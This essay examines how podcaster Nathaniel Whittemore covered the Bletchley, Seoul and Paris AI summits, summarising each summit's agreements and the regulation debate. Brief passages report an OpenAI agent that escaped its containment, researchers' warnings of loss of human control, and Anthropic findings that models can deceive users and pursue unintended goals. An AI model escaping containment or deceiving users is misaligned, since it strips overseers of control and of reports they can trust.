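# Nathaniel Whittemore on the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

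## Whittemore's programme and the three summits

Nathaniel Whittemore, known on air as NLW, hosts The AI Daily Brief, a podcast of news and commentary on artificial intelligence. He started it in April 2023 as The AI Breakdown, seven months before the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Between the first and the third, officials' attention moved from AI's dangers towards its economic promise. Whittemore, who also runs a company that trains businesses to use AI, covered that period in his daily commentary.

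His coverage needs some care as evidence about the summits. Much of what listeners hear is other people's writing, which he reads aloud before commenting on it, and an episode's title or show notes may give its subject without giving his opinion. The audience he makes the programme for also affects what anyone can conclude from it.

### From The AI Breakdown to The AI Daily Brief

Whittemore has published *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)* since 4 April 2023, and it covered policy almost from the start. Its catalogue includes a ten-minute episode from 12 April on whether the US government should review and license AI tools, a question on which the Biden administration had just invited public comment. In May he asked whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was trying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up protecting established firms from competitors. In September,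 some weeks before the Bletchley summit, Senator Chuck Schumer gathered the heads of the largest technology companies in Washington for what the episode notes call an AI summit, and Whittemore ended the title of his episode about it with the question "Did Anything Get Done?"

The new name appears in his notes from 9 May 2024, and he used it alongside the old one for some weeks. It echoes "the Brief", his existing name for the headlines at the top of each episode. The programme was therefore called The AI Breakdown at the time of the Bletchley summit and The AI Daily Brief by the Paris summit, while the Seoul summit fell during the changeover. The Breakdown is a separate, older daily podcast of his on cryptocurrency, which the crypto media company Blockworks has since bought, according to Eyes & Ears of Europe's *Podcast Tip* (2025).

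The show's description of itself has hardly changed. It still lists creative tools such as Midjourney, disruption to work and industry, and the philosophical questions of "advanced general intelligence, alignment and x-risk". (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend; x-risk, or existential risk, is the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) But the balance of subjects has shifted. In late August and early September 2026, Whittemore gave most of his main segments in *The AI Daily Brief* to practical advice on which model is worth paying for, how a company can avoid depending on a single supplier, and how to begin coding with AI. The exception was an episode on an OpenAI agent that had escaped its containment. Episodes had also grown to between 26 and 34 minutes.

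The sponsors also suggest an audience of managers. In 2023 they included NetSuite, which sells business management software, and Supermanage, an AI tool for managers' one-to-one meetings. By September 2026 a single episode had eight sponsors, including the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, the cloud company Rackspace Technology and several firms selling AI agents or AI-written software to businesses. KPMG was already a sponsor in January 2025, when Whittemore interviewed Stephen Chase, its executive in charge of AI, for a fifty-minute episode. Not every listener is a manager, though. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, a reviewer on Apple's listing for The AI Daily Brief recommended it to everyone from novices to people working at the frontier.

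Whittemore has a commercial stake in Superintelligent, the company he founded and runs. In September 2023 he advertised it as one-to-one AI mentoring for creators. By April 2024 it had become a library of more than 300 video tutorials, and by January 2025 he was offering companies an "Agent Readiness Audit", which assessed how prepared they were to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The 2026 notes advertise a training course on agents for executives. His income therefore depends to a fair degree on companies adopting AI. That is a reason to look closely at his arguments when he weighs regulation against faster development, though it does not show that they are wrong.

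In one case, sponsorship came close to the subject of the summits. The notes to The AI Breakdown show that its October 2023 episode on the Bletchley summit carried an advertisement for a podcast from a16z crypto, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Two days earlier, in an episode with the same sponsor, Whittemore had read out *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, argues for faster technological progress. But on 21 October he read a direct reply to Andreessen by Steven Levy of *Wired*, so the sponsorship did not keep the opposing case off the programme, at least that week.

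### How he builds a policy episode

In a weekday episode, Whittemore normally runs through several headlines and then turns to one main subject, which usually supplies the title. During a week of travel in June 2023, he released only the headlines. A search of episode titles could miss his views on a summit, because he could have discussed it for three or four minutes in the headlines of an episode whose title was about a new chatbot. In December 2023, for example, he covered tension around the EU's AI Act in the headlines of an episode about start-up fundraising.

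In July 2024, when he was producing two daily podcasts, Whittemore told the online publication Every how he gathered material. Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (2024) lists his tools as Google News, the news aggregator Feedly, the AI search tool Perplexity and bookmarks on the social network X. He so draws on X posts as well as newspaper articles, and his notes sometimes link to the posts he used.

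*Why the Data Center Fight Has Little to Do With AI* (2026), a 5 August episode of The AI Daily Brief, shows how the programme combines headlines with a main segment. In the headlines, Whittemore covered a secret White House framework for testing AI safety, security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, a proposed ban on Chinese optical equipment and SpaceX's first public earnings report. The main segment drew on a 6,000-word investigation by the writer Jasmine Sun. The segment's argument was that local opposition to data centres stems more from distrust of powerful technology companies and a loss of public agency than from AI itself, and that the companies building them must change how they deal with communities.

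A summary attributes this argument to the episode as a whole, but the episode combines the work of at least two people. Sun did the reporting, and Whittemore read the piece and commented on it. Whittemore chose the piece and the title, so he evidently thought the argument worth his listeners' time. To tell how far he agreed with each step, one would have to listen for where he stops reading and starts to comment.

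The problem is worse in the weekend episodes, which he has called "long reads", because he spends most of them reading aloud. On 1 October 2023 he read excerpts from a *New York Times* essay that divided the AI debate into three factions, then discussed what the essay might have missed. On 25 November, three weeks after Bletchley, he read two opposing opinion pieces from *The Hill*, one favouring industry self-regulation and the other calling for urgent government action. A thirty-second excerpt from that episode could make Whittemore appear to support either side.

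Sometimes his notes go further and attribute a position to him. In those for "How We Deal With Rogue AI" (27 August 2026), the episode on the escaped OpenAI agent, he examines why "effective safeguards must evolve from observed problems rather than imagined futures". That view bears on any summit called to discuss dangers that have not yet occurred. But it dates from nearly three years after Bletchley and follows a real incident, so he may not have held it in the same form in 2023.

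### The summits and the vocabulary

The governments involved planned a series of summits from the outset. According to Curious Hours' *AI Safety Summit EXPLAINED*, they were to meet in South Korea six months after Bletchley and then in France. The Bletchley dates below come from the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, and the official name of the second meeting comes from CSIS's *AI Seoul Summit, U.S.-China AI Safety Readout, and the Zhousidun Dataset*.

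| Date | Place | Host | Official title | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India | AI Action Summit | Paris statement |

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration (Fortune, 2023), while 16 companies made the Seoul commitments. The Paris statement was again meant for governments to sign, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

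*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Centre for Future Generations describes them as the most advanced foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied collections of data and which can do many different tasks. Its examples from the time of Bletchley include ChatGPT, Claude and the image generator Midjourney. Because the definition moves with the technology, a promise about "frontier" systems covers different models each year without anyone rewriting it. One reason the Centre gives for singling these systems out is that even their developers do not fully understand how they reach their outputs.

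*AI safety* means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including deliberate misuse, malfunction and loss of human control. British officials preparing for Bletchley named two broad categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, according to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub at George Washington University, and some campaign groups objected that this overlooked more immediate risks to individuals. People therefore disagreed about what the term covered before the first summit opened, and someone could reject the summit's agenda while caring a lot about harm from AI.

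An *accelerationist* favours faster AI development with few legal limits. Whittemore's use of the word shifted from one camp among people who work on or write about AI to the policy of the US government. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an advisory board on AI safety and security, and the notes to The Breakdown Network's *The AI Breakdown* describe criticism of it from across the AI community, "from safety advocates to accelerationists". Ten months later, after a speech by Vice President JD Vance, Whittemore applied the word to American AI as a whole in the title of his episode on the Paris summit.

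### The episodes on the summits

Two traceable episodes deal with a summit by name, and three others from the same weeks take up the arguments around one.

- 18 October 2023: "China-US AI Tensions and AI Safety Summit Controversy" (18 minutes). Whittemore discussed new US restrictions on chip exports to China, together with what his notes call "drama around the AI Safety Summit".
- 21 October 2023: "AI Leaders Call for International Panel on AI Safety" (15 minutes). Besides Levy's reply to Andreessen, he read an article in the *Financial Times* by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who proposed the panel in the title.
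- 23 October 2023: "Can We Have AI Progress and AI Safety at the Same Time?" (24 minutes). The subject was a policy proposal from prominent figures in AI for continuing beneficial development while preserving safety and democracy.
- 24 May 2024: "The Big Shift in AI Safety Discourse" (8 minutes). This was a reading and discussion of a Bloomberg opinion column published on 21 May, the day the Seoul summit opened.
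- 13 February 2025 (the date of its listing): "The Accelerationist Age of American AI". Here the Paris summit and Vance's speech were the main subject.

The streaming service Global Player carries the Paris episode, and Whittemore's notes are the evidence for the other four. The list may well be incomplete because he covers so much in the headlines.

The shift in the title of the May 2024 episode is more likely to be the one under way in the US Senate than anything agreed in Seoul, although the episode's date and title suggest a verdict on the summit. The web address of the Bloomberg column contains the words "AI safety is dead" and Chuck Schumer's name. A week before the episode, Whittemore had covered a roadmap for AI legislation from a group of US senators. He described it as "innovation-forward" and as focused on the threat from China, and noted that many people on the safety side were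 unhappy with it.

Of the two episodes that name a summit, Whittemore recorded the first two weeks before Bletchley, when the declaration was still unpublished, and the second after Vance had spoken in Paris. The October 2023 episode can therefore show what he thought of the preparations and the quarrels over them, but not what he thought the summit achieved.

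## Summits about safety: Bletchley Park and Seoul

### The case for a summit on frontier risks

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who called the Bletchley summit, made his case for it at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, six days before it opened. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he calls himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and admits he would rather have talked about its opportunities, but he says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* (2023) also quotes his warning that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. The intelligence services had also alerted him to cyber-attacks and disinformation. According to *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, he placed a complete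 loss of human control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases".

Sunak did not claim that disaster was likely. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported him saying that the risks were nothing to lose sleep over. But until then, he said at Bletchley, only the companies developing new AI models had tested them for safety, and The Spectator's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) quotes his view that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". On this view, even a small chance of very great harm was reason enough for governments to act if no outsider could measure it. Because several countries were building the technology, he thought governments had to begin by talking to all the leading AI powers, including China.

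Another argument was about timing. Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had set up to evaluate the most capable models. In a progress report written when the team was 18 weeks old and quoted in *On the UK Summit*, he expected that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could bring another significant jump in capability. If he was right, a government that waited for proof of danger before learning to test models would still be learning when those models went on sale.

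Leading researchers went further than Sunak. In an October 2023 position paper, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the techniques behind current AI, and their co-authors warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Their reason, according to the newsletter Obsolete, was that nobody yet had a dependable way of making AI systems act in line with complex values. The newsletter also describes a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, the largest on the subject. The median respondent put the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) would cause an existential catastrophe at 5 per cent or more, and gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2047. A year earlier, that date had been 2060. These are guesses about an event with no precedent, but they show that the worry was common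 in the field.

Another group wanted a new institution. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, Mustafa Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues argued that such a panel would help inform policymakers and the public. The group included Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, whose newspaper article Whittemore read on air, as well as the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Suleyman and Amodei both ran companies that built frontier models. They knew the technology well and had an interest in how governments would treat it.

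### What Bletchley produced

The governments published the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the summit's first day. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called it the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks and stressed that every country present had signed, including the United States and China. The signatories first addressed AI's existing uses and harms, then described frontier AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Cybersecurity and biotechnology were among their main concerns.

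The declaration binds its signatories to very little. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) lists the two parts of the declaration's agenda, which are identifying the dangers the signatories share and "building respective risk-based policies". "Respective" means that each government writes its own policies, and the declaration sets no concrete goals for them, so a government could sign and comply without changing anything at home.

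A smaller group of eleven government signatories and eight companies made a more specific agreement to work together on safety tests of new models before their release. *Has UK cracked code on AI safety* (2023) lists the EU, the US, the UK, Australia and Japan among the governments, and Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta among the companies. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, did not take part. Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reports Sunak's claim that the public would no longer have to rely on technology firms "marking their own homework". The claim was somewhat generous, because the arrangement was voluntary and a firm could still decline to hand over its model. Sunak himself thanked the companies for deepening Britain's "privileged access" to their systems.

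AISI was to do the testing for Britain. Sunak announced it in his Royal Society speech and launched it at the end of the summit, and Hogarth's taskforce became the new institute. He wanted its evaluations ready before companies deployed their next generation of models in 2024. At the launch, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced partnerships with a new American institute and the government of Singapore. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* explains that governments might start with such an institute because they often need time to gather information and consider the options before they regulate a new technology. AISI was a research body, not a regulator, so it could report that a model was dangerous but could not forbid its release.

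The summit also commissioned an expert report on the state of AI science, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Every country agreed to nominate experts, and Bengio agreed to chair the first edition. Of the promises made at Bletchley, this one has most clearly been kept. The panel published an interim report in May 2024, according to *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*. The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) dates the second full report to 3 February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts across 30 countries.

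### Whittemore's coverage in October and November 2023

Whittemore paid more attention to the run-up to Bletchley than to its result. His episode of 18 October dealt with the controversy over the summit. Campaign groups and some academics thought the agenda was too narrow. Sunak recalled at Bletchley that some people had not wanted China invited and others had thought it would never agree to anything. Several European leaders had also decided to stay away. The same episode covered tensions between China and the United States, so Whittemore probably discussed China's invitation, though his notes do not show which side he took.

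Sunak said that both those who had predicted no agreement with China was possible and those who had opposed inviting it were wrong. China's signature shows that the first group was wrong. It is weaker evidence against the second, because China signed a statement without obligations and stayed out of the testing agreement.

Over the next ten days Whittemore gave three episodes to people who wanted governments to take AI's risks more seriously. "AI Leaders Call for International Panel on AI Safety", on 21 October, featured the article by Suleyman and Schmidt. "Can We Have AI Progress and AI Safety at the Same Time?", on 23 October, seems to have covered the same subject as "How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy", an essay in *TIME* by Bengio and the researcher Daniel Privitera. "Hinton and Bengio on Managing AI Risks", on 28 October, was, judging by its title,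 about the position paper on loss of control. His choices show that he thought the precautionary case deserved a hearing just before the summit. They are weak evidence that he accepted it, because he had read out Andreessen's manifesto for faster progress in the same month.

In The AI Daily Brief's *Biden EO; Musk to Attend AI Safety Summit; Google Invests in Anthropic* (2023), a newsletter dated 31 October that accompanied the podcast, Whittemore wrote that the summit "gets a boost" from Elon Musk's decision to attend. He added that after the European withdrawals, "this should provide some momentum". The remark sounds friendly to the summit, or at least suggests that he saw low attendance as a problem for it. He did not say whether Sunak had chosen the right risks to discuss.

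In the same newsletter, under the heading "Uh Oh", Whittemore linked to a post by the biosecurity researcher Nikki Teran on whether releasing the weights of large language models would give many people access to pandemic agents. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who has them can run and modify it.) Her answer was "yes, probably". Biological misuse was one of the dangers Sunak had put at the centre of his case, and Whittemore's heading suggests some alarm about it, though two half-joking words are weak evidence.

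Whittemore seems not to have returned to the summit after it ended. In his newsletter's archive, the headlines from the first three weeks of November include Apple's plans for AI, OpenAI's developer conference, and the removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but none mentions what the governments had agreed. There is no traceable episode on the outcome either, so his opinion of the Bletchley Declaration is unknown.

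### Objections to Bletchley, and the replies

Many critics thought the summit neglected harm AI was already causing. Experts told Computer Weekly that Sunak still gave too much attention to catastrophic but speculative risks. Lionel Tarassenko, a professor of electrical engineering, doubted the method behind such warnings. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he points out that extrapolation is very inexact and gives results "often no better than random".

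Kamala Harris, then US vice president, was the most prominent person to press the point. In a speech in London on 1 November, before she joined the summit, she argued that some present harms feel existential to the people who suffer them, and gave the example of an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted "AI safety" to cover such harms as well as frontier risks. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes her rejecting the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

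In the summit's defence, the declaration does recognise existing harms, and Sunak said that delegates had examined bias and misinformation as well as loss of control. But GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* notes that jobs barely came up until Sunak interviewed Musk after the closing press conference, when Musk predicted that AI would eliminate a great many of them. Harris's complaint therefore applies more to the discussions than to the declaration. Tarassenko's is weaker against AISI than against the speeches, because the institute tests existing models and so does not have to extrapolate very far.

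Another worry was that large companies would capture the rules, a question Whittemore had raised about OpenAI in May. Ben's Bites' *AI safety summit* summarises an essay that the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote the week of the summit. Thompson argued that big technology companies and AI researchers were lobbying for heavy regulation, probably to lock in their market positions. The British government had involved those companies in the process. According to MIRI (2023), a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, it asked seven of them to outline their safety policies before the summit: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

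But Bletchley produced no rules for companies to capture. Six months later Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation of AI, accused big technology firms of the opposite strategy, drawing attention away from existential risk to stave off meaningful regulation. He compared their lobbying to that of tobacco companies. Thompson and Tegmark could each be right about different rules, since a firm may welcome a licence that its smaller rivals cannot afford and still oppose a law that could stop its next model. The more likely problem at Bletchley was that AISI needed the companies' consent to see their models, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

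The remaining objection, that nothing was binding, is true. Sunak told reporters that binding requirements would probably be necessary at some point, but that governments needed to test advanced models further before they passed laws. This was a reasonable position in 2023, when few people outside the companies had tested the models. But a government could evidently demand test results before it had settled the rest of its policy, as the United States had already done. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that, as Whittemore told his newsletter readers, required developers of advanced models to share information from their testing and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

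### Seoul and the companies' promises

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes the second summit as a "mini summit" held partly online over two days, with innovation and inclusivity on the agenda alongside safety. CSIS judged that Seoul had kept up the momentum from Bletchley. Semafor took the much lower attendance as a sign of diminishing interest in safety, but attendance is a doubtful measure of an event that people could join from home. No episode by Whittemore on the Seoul summit could be found.

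Governments again promised to cooperate, with 27 countries and the EU committing to work on "severe risks", according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. The companies' promises were more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI from China, whose government had not joined the testing agreement six months earlier. The Center for AI Safety equated the commitments with what Anthropic calls a Responsible Scaling Policy, under which a developer must have safeguards in place before each advance in capability.

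A company that signed took on three tasks:

1. Set a threshold for intolerable risk. The company decides in advance what level of severe risk it would refuse to accept. It might, for instance, choose the point at which a model gives a person without training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. Publish a framework. This document explains how the company will test for the danger and which safeguards it will apply as a model approaches the threshold. The signatories had until the next summit, in France, to publish.
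3. Stop if necessary. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company must not develop or deploy the model.

The third promise is the only one that would require a company to stop, and it depends entirely on the threshold each company sets for itself under the first. A company that sets a high threshold, or words it vaguely, may never have to stop, while a more cautious competitor with an equally capable model would. The commitments include no common threshold and no penalty for a company that changes its own.

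Most signatories did publish. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, the model evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, ten of them Seoul signatories. By that count, six of the 16 signatories had missed the deadline. Compliance in 2026 is harder to establish, because companies may have revised their policies since publishing them. Outsiders can judge whether a company has kept its promise to stop only if they learn that a model has crossed the threshold, and for that they depend largely on tests that the company runs or permits.

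## Opportunity before safety: Vance's speech in Paris

### What Vance told the summit

France had begun to turn the summit away from safety before Vance arrived. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and the new word in the summit's name, "action", largely meant adopting the technology. More than 1,000 people took part in Paris, whereas the British had capped attendance at Bletchley at 100. At the summit, France announced over €109 billion of investment in its AI sector.

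Vance had been vice president for three weeks, and this was his first speech abroad. He spoke for about fifteen minutes on the morning of 11 February. In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he thanks his hosts and then explains that his subject is AI opportunity and not AI safety, which he recalls as the theme of an earlier summit. Conferences on new technology, he thought, were often too risk averse, and AI called for the opposite attitude. He made four points:

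1. The United States would keep its AI the "gold standard" worldwide and remain the partner of choice for other countries. The administration would ensure that companies built the most powerful systems in America, with chips designed and made there.
2. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
3. AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool of authoritarian censorship. His example was image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.
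4. AI policy would put American workers first. Vance expected higher wages and new jobs, and he said that AI would "never replace human beings".

Vance's argument about regulation was the part of his speech most relevant to the earlier summits. He compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and warned that this new industrial revolution would never happen if rules deterred innovators from taking risks. He also thought rules would protect companies that already dominated the market. He said those asking politicians for the most aggressive regulation were very often these incumbents, so a government should ask whether a proposed safety rule would help the public or the company proposing it. Whittemore had raised much the same question about OpenAI in May 2023.

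*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance's assurance that his position did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". But the dangers he promised to act against came from hostile governments, which he accused of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. His main remark about the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley was that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

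### The case for fewer rules

On the day of the speech, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which praised Vance for choosing "permissionless innovation" over the precautionary principle. Under permissionless innovation, developers can release new products without first asking a regulator, and the government deals with harms as they appear. Under the precautionary principle, the government restricts a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm, if the possible harm is serious enough.

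The strongest argument for Vance's position is that technologies are hard to judge in advance, and regulators have a reason to be too strict. They will face complaints if they approve a harmful product, but nobody can complain about losing a medical treatment or a business that never existed. Their rules also cost small companies proportionately more, because a start-up needs lawyers too but has far less revenue to pay them. Vance's example was the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He said smaller companies faced endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and some had simply blocked users in the EU.

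R Street also argued that if regulation weakens Western technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and the loss will include privacy and free speech as well as income. The institute took the recent success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as a warning that America's lead was not secure. It blamed Europe's loss of competitiveness on layers of restrictive digital policy. The Free Press described Europe more bluntly as a would-be leader in regulation that "lacks an actual AI industry".

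That is an exaggeration, since France had Mistral, a developer of large language models, but Europe was plainly behind. It is harder to show that regulation was the cause. Vance cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States, and credited America's "open regulatory environment". The estimate is not evidence for that explanation, and America also had deeper capital markets and the largest cloud computing companies.

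The two European laws Vance named are weak evidence about the effects of AI safety rules. The GDPR covers personal data and the Digital Services Act covers online content, and neither requires anyone to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities. The EU's AI Act comes closer, but its first prohibitions had applied for only nine days when he spoke, so they could hardly explain why Europe had fallen behind.

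The evidence on incumbents was mixed even in Paris. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, whose company had as large an advantage as any, told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more". Anthropic asked for government enforcement, which fits Vance's suspicion better. His question about who benefits is worth asking of any company, including one that asks for no rules.

Some who shared Vance's dislike of regulation still objected to his speech. The Cato Institute's *The White House's Confused & Chilling Message on AI Regulation* criticises his demands on future American AI systems as "speech-threatening and trade-restricting". A government that promises to keep AI free of ideological bias is also regulating it, because some official has to decide what counts as bias.

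### Whittemore on the "accelerationist age"

Whittemore made the speech his main subject in *The Accelerationist Age of American AI*. His notes reduce Vance's four points to one, that the United States was "doubling down on AI acceleration, prioritizing development over regulation". They mention the criticism of European policy but not the promise to workers or the passage on censorship. They also don't name any supporters or critics whose reactions he may have read out, so they don't show which side got more airtime.

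The title could express approval, alarm or neither. Its reference to an accelerationist age of American AI means that one camp's programme in the AI debate had become national policy. That was a fair description of what Vance had announced, and people who hated the speech described it in similar terms.

Whittemore came closer to a judgement in his last sentence on the summit, where he wrote that the EU was "scrambling to adapt" and that its leaders were "acknowledging" that heavy regulation had hindered progress. "Acknowledging" usually implies that the claim is true, so if he chose the word with care, he agreed with Vance that European rules were too heavy, though someone can think that and still want governments to test frontier models. But this is a single verb in a promotional summary, and he may only have been reporting the leaders' view. His notes support describing American policy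 as "accelerationist" but don't show whether he welcomed it.

His commercial interests don't settle the matter either. The episode advertised his own company's Agent Readiness Audit, which sells better when businesses are keen to adopt AI. But another sponsor was Vanta, which promises to "simplify compliance" and so earns money from the rules companies have to follow.

The European leaders' speeches make it easier to check how far Europe was retreating. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after Vance, who did not stay to listen. According to CSIS, she too emphasised action and optimism. She said leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced InvestAI, a programme that would add €50 billion to the €150 billion already pledged by a group of European companies and investors. Macron described a European model of AI that protected intellectual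 property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he left out fundamental rights and trustworthiness, on which the EU had based its approach since 2020.

The Commission also planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. It listed the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, adopted on the day of Vance's speech, because it foresaw no agreement on the text. The AI Act stayed in force. Whittemore was right that the EU was adapting, but his word "acknowledging" may be too strong, because in CSIS's summary of the two speeches, neither leader blamed European regulation for holding AI back.

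### The Paris statement and the two refusals

Vance's speech cannot have shaped the Paris statement, because diplomats had already drafted it. Officials circulated a copy, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 7 February, four days before he spoke.

The AI Action Summit's final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six priorities: widening access to AI, making it trustworthy and safe, encouraging innovation without concentrating the market, improving AI's effects on work, making it environmentally sustainable and coordinating its governance. The signatories had fewer specific plans. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also planned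 an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on its effects on jobs.

Safety takes up one short paragraph near the end. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. They do not mention biological weapons or loss of control, and add nothing to what the companies promised at Seoul.

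Fifty-seven states signed, counting Estonia once (the published list has it twice). Most reports gave 60 or 61, which included blocs such as the EU. China and India signed, as did some private bodies, including the AI company Hugging Face.

The Law Gazette noted that the US government gave no official reason for declining to sign. CSIS reported that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That account is second-hand, but it fits what Vance said about ideological bias and international rules. On the Lawfare podcast, Alexandra Reeve Givens, whose Center for Democracy and Technology had signed, spoke of the "scary vacuum that is left when the U.S. is silent" on AI governance.

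Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason. In BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson says Britain agreed with much of the text but thought the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) adds that Downing Street denied following the Americans. Twycross (2025), a culture minister, repeated the explanation in a letter to another member of the House of Lords that July, and noted that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

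Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. The complaint about security makes sense, because the countries at Bletchley had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns and the Paris text omitted both. The complaint about clarity is less convincing, because Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit, and the declaration there set no concrete goals either. The government could also have been influenced by wanting to stay close to Washington, whatever Downing Street said. It renamed AISI three days later, which fits that explanation and the official one equally well.

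### The critics and their critics

Many safety researchers thought the summit had set aside the risks that governments had first met to discuss. Yoshua Bengio, who had led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, wrote that science showed major risks within a time frame that required leaders to take them much more seriously. "The summit missed this opportunity," he added in a post quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). His panel had published its first full report about a week earlier.

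Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* compares the Paris summit with the promises made at Seoul, where companies had agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, and concludes that Paris "ignored them entirely". This is a little unfair, because the summit's statement does note the commitments. But CSIS observed that none of the companies that had published safety frameworks presented them at the event; they showed new products instead.

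In a statement Anthropic published, Dario Amodei also called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems with the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on AI's security risks, its effects on the economy, and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. He largely agreed with Vance on the last, but they differed widely on the economy, since Amodei thought AI could bring the largest change to the world's labour market in history.

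On security, Amodei cited Bengio's report and Anthropic's own research. The report, which drew on nearly 100 experts, described how general-purpose AI could contribute to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Anthropic had found that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals, even after training that looks innocuous. Amodei welcomed the companies' safety plans but wanted governments to enforce transparency about them and to help measure dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, with outside evaluators taking part.

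Some people who shared these fears were glad that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the statement. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. The blogger thezvi collected similar reactions in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, was "proud of the US & UK" because the statement had sidelined weapons and loss of control.

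Others thought the summit was right to shift its focus away from safety. A contributor to Tech Policy Press thought existential risks were far-fetched and was pleased that Paris had largely ignored them. He wished the US and Britain had signed, since their signatures would have confirmed the shift. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed part of the move away from "AI safety" but thought the summit had failed to give AI regulation a shared direction.

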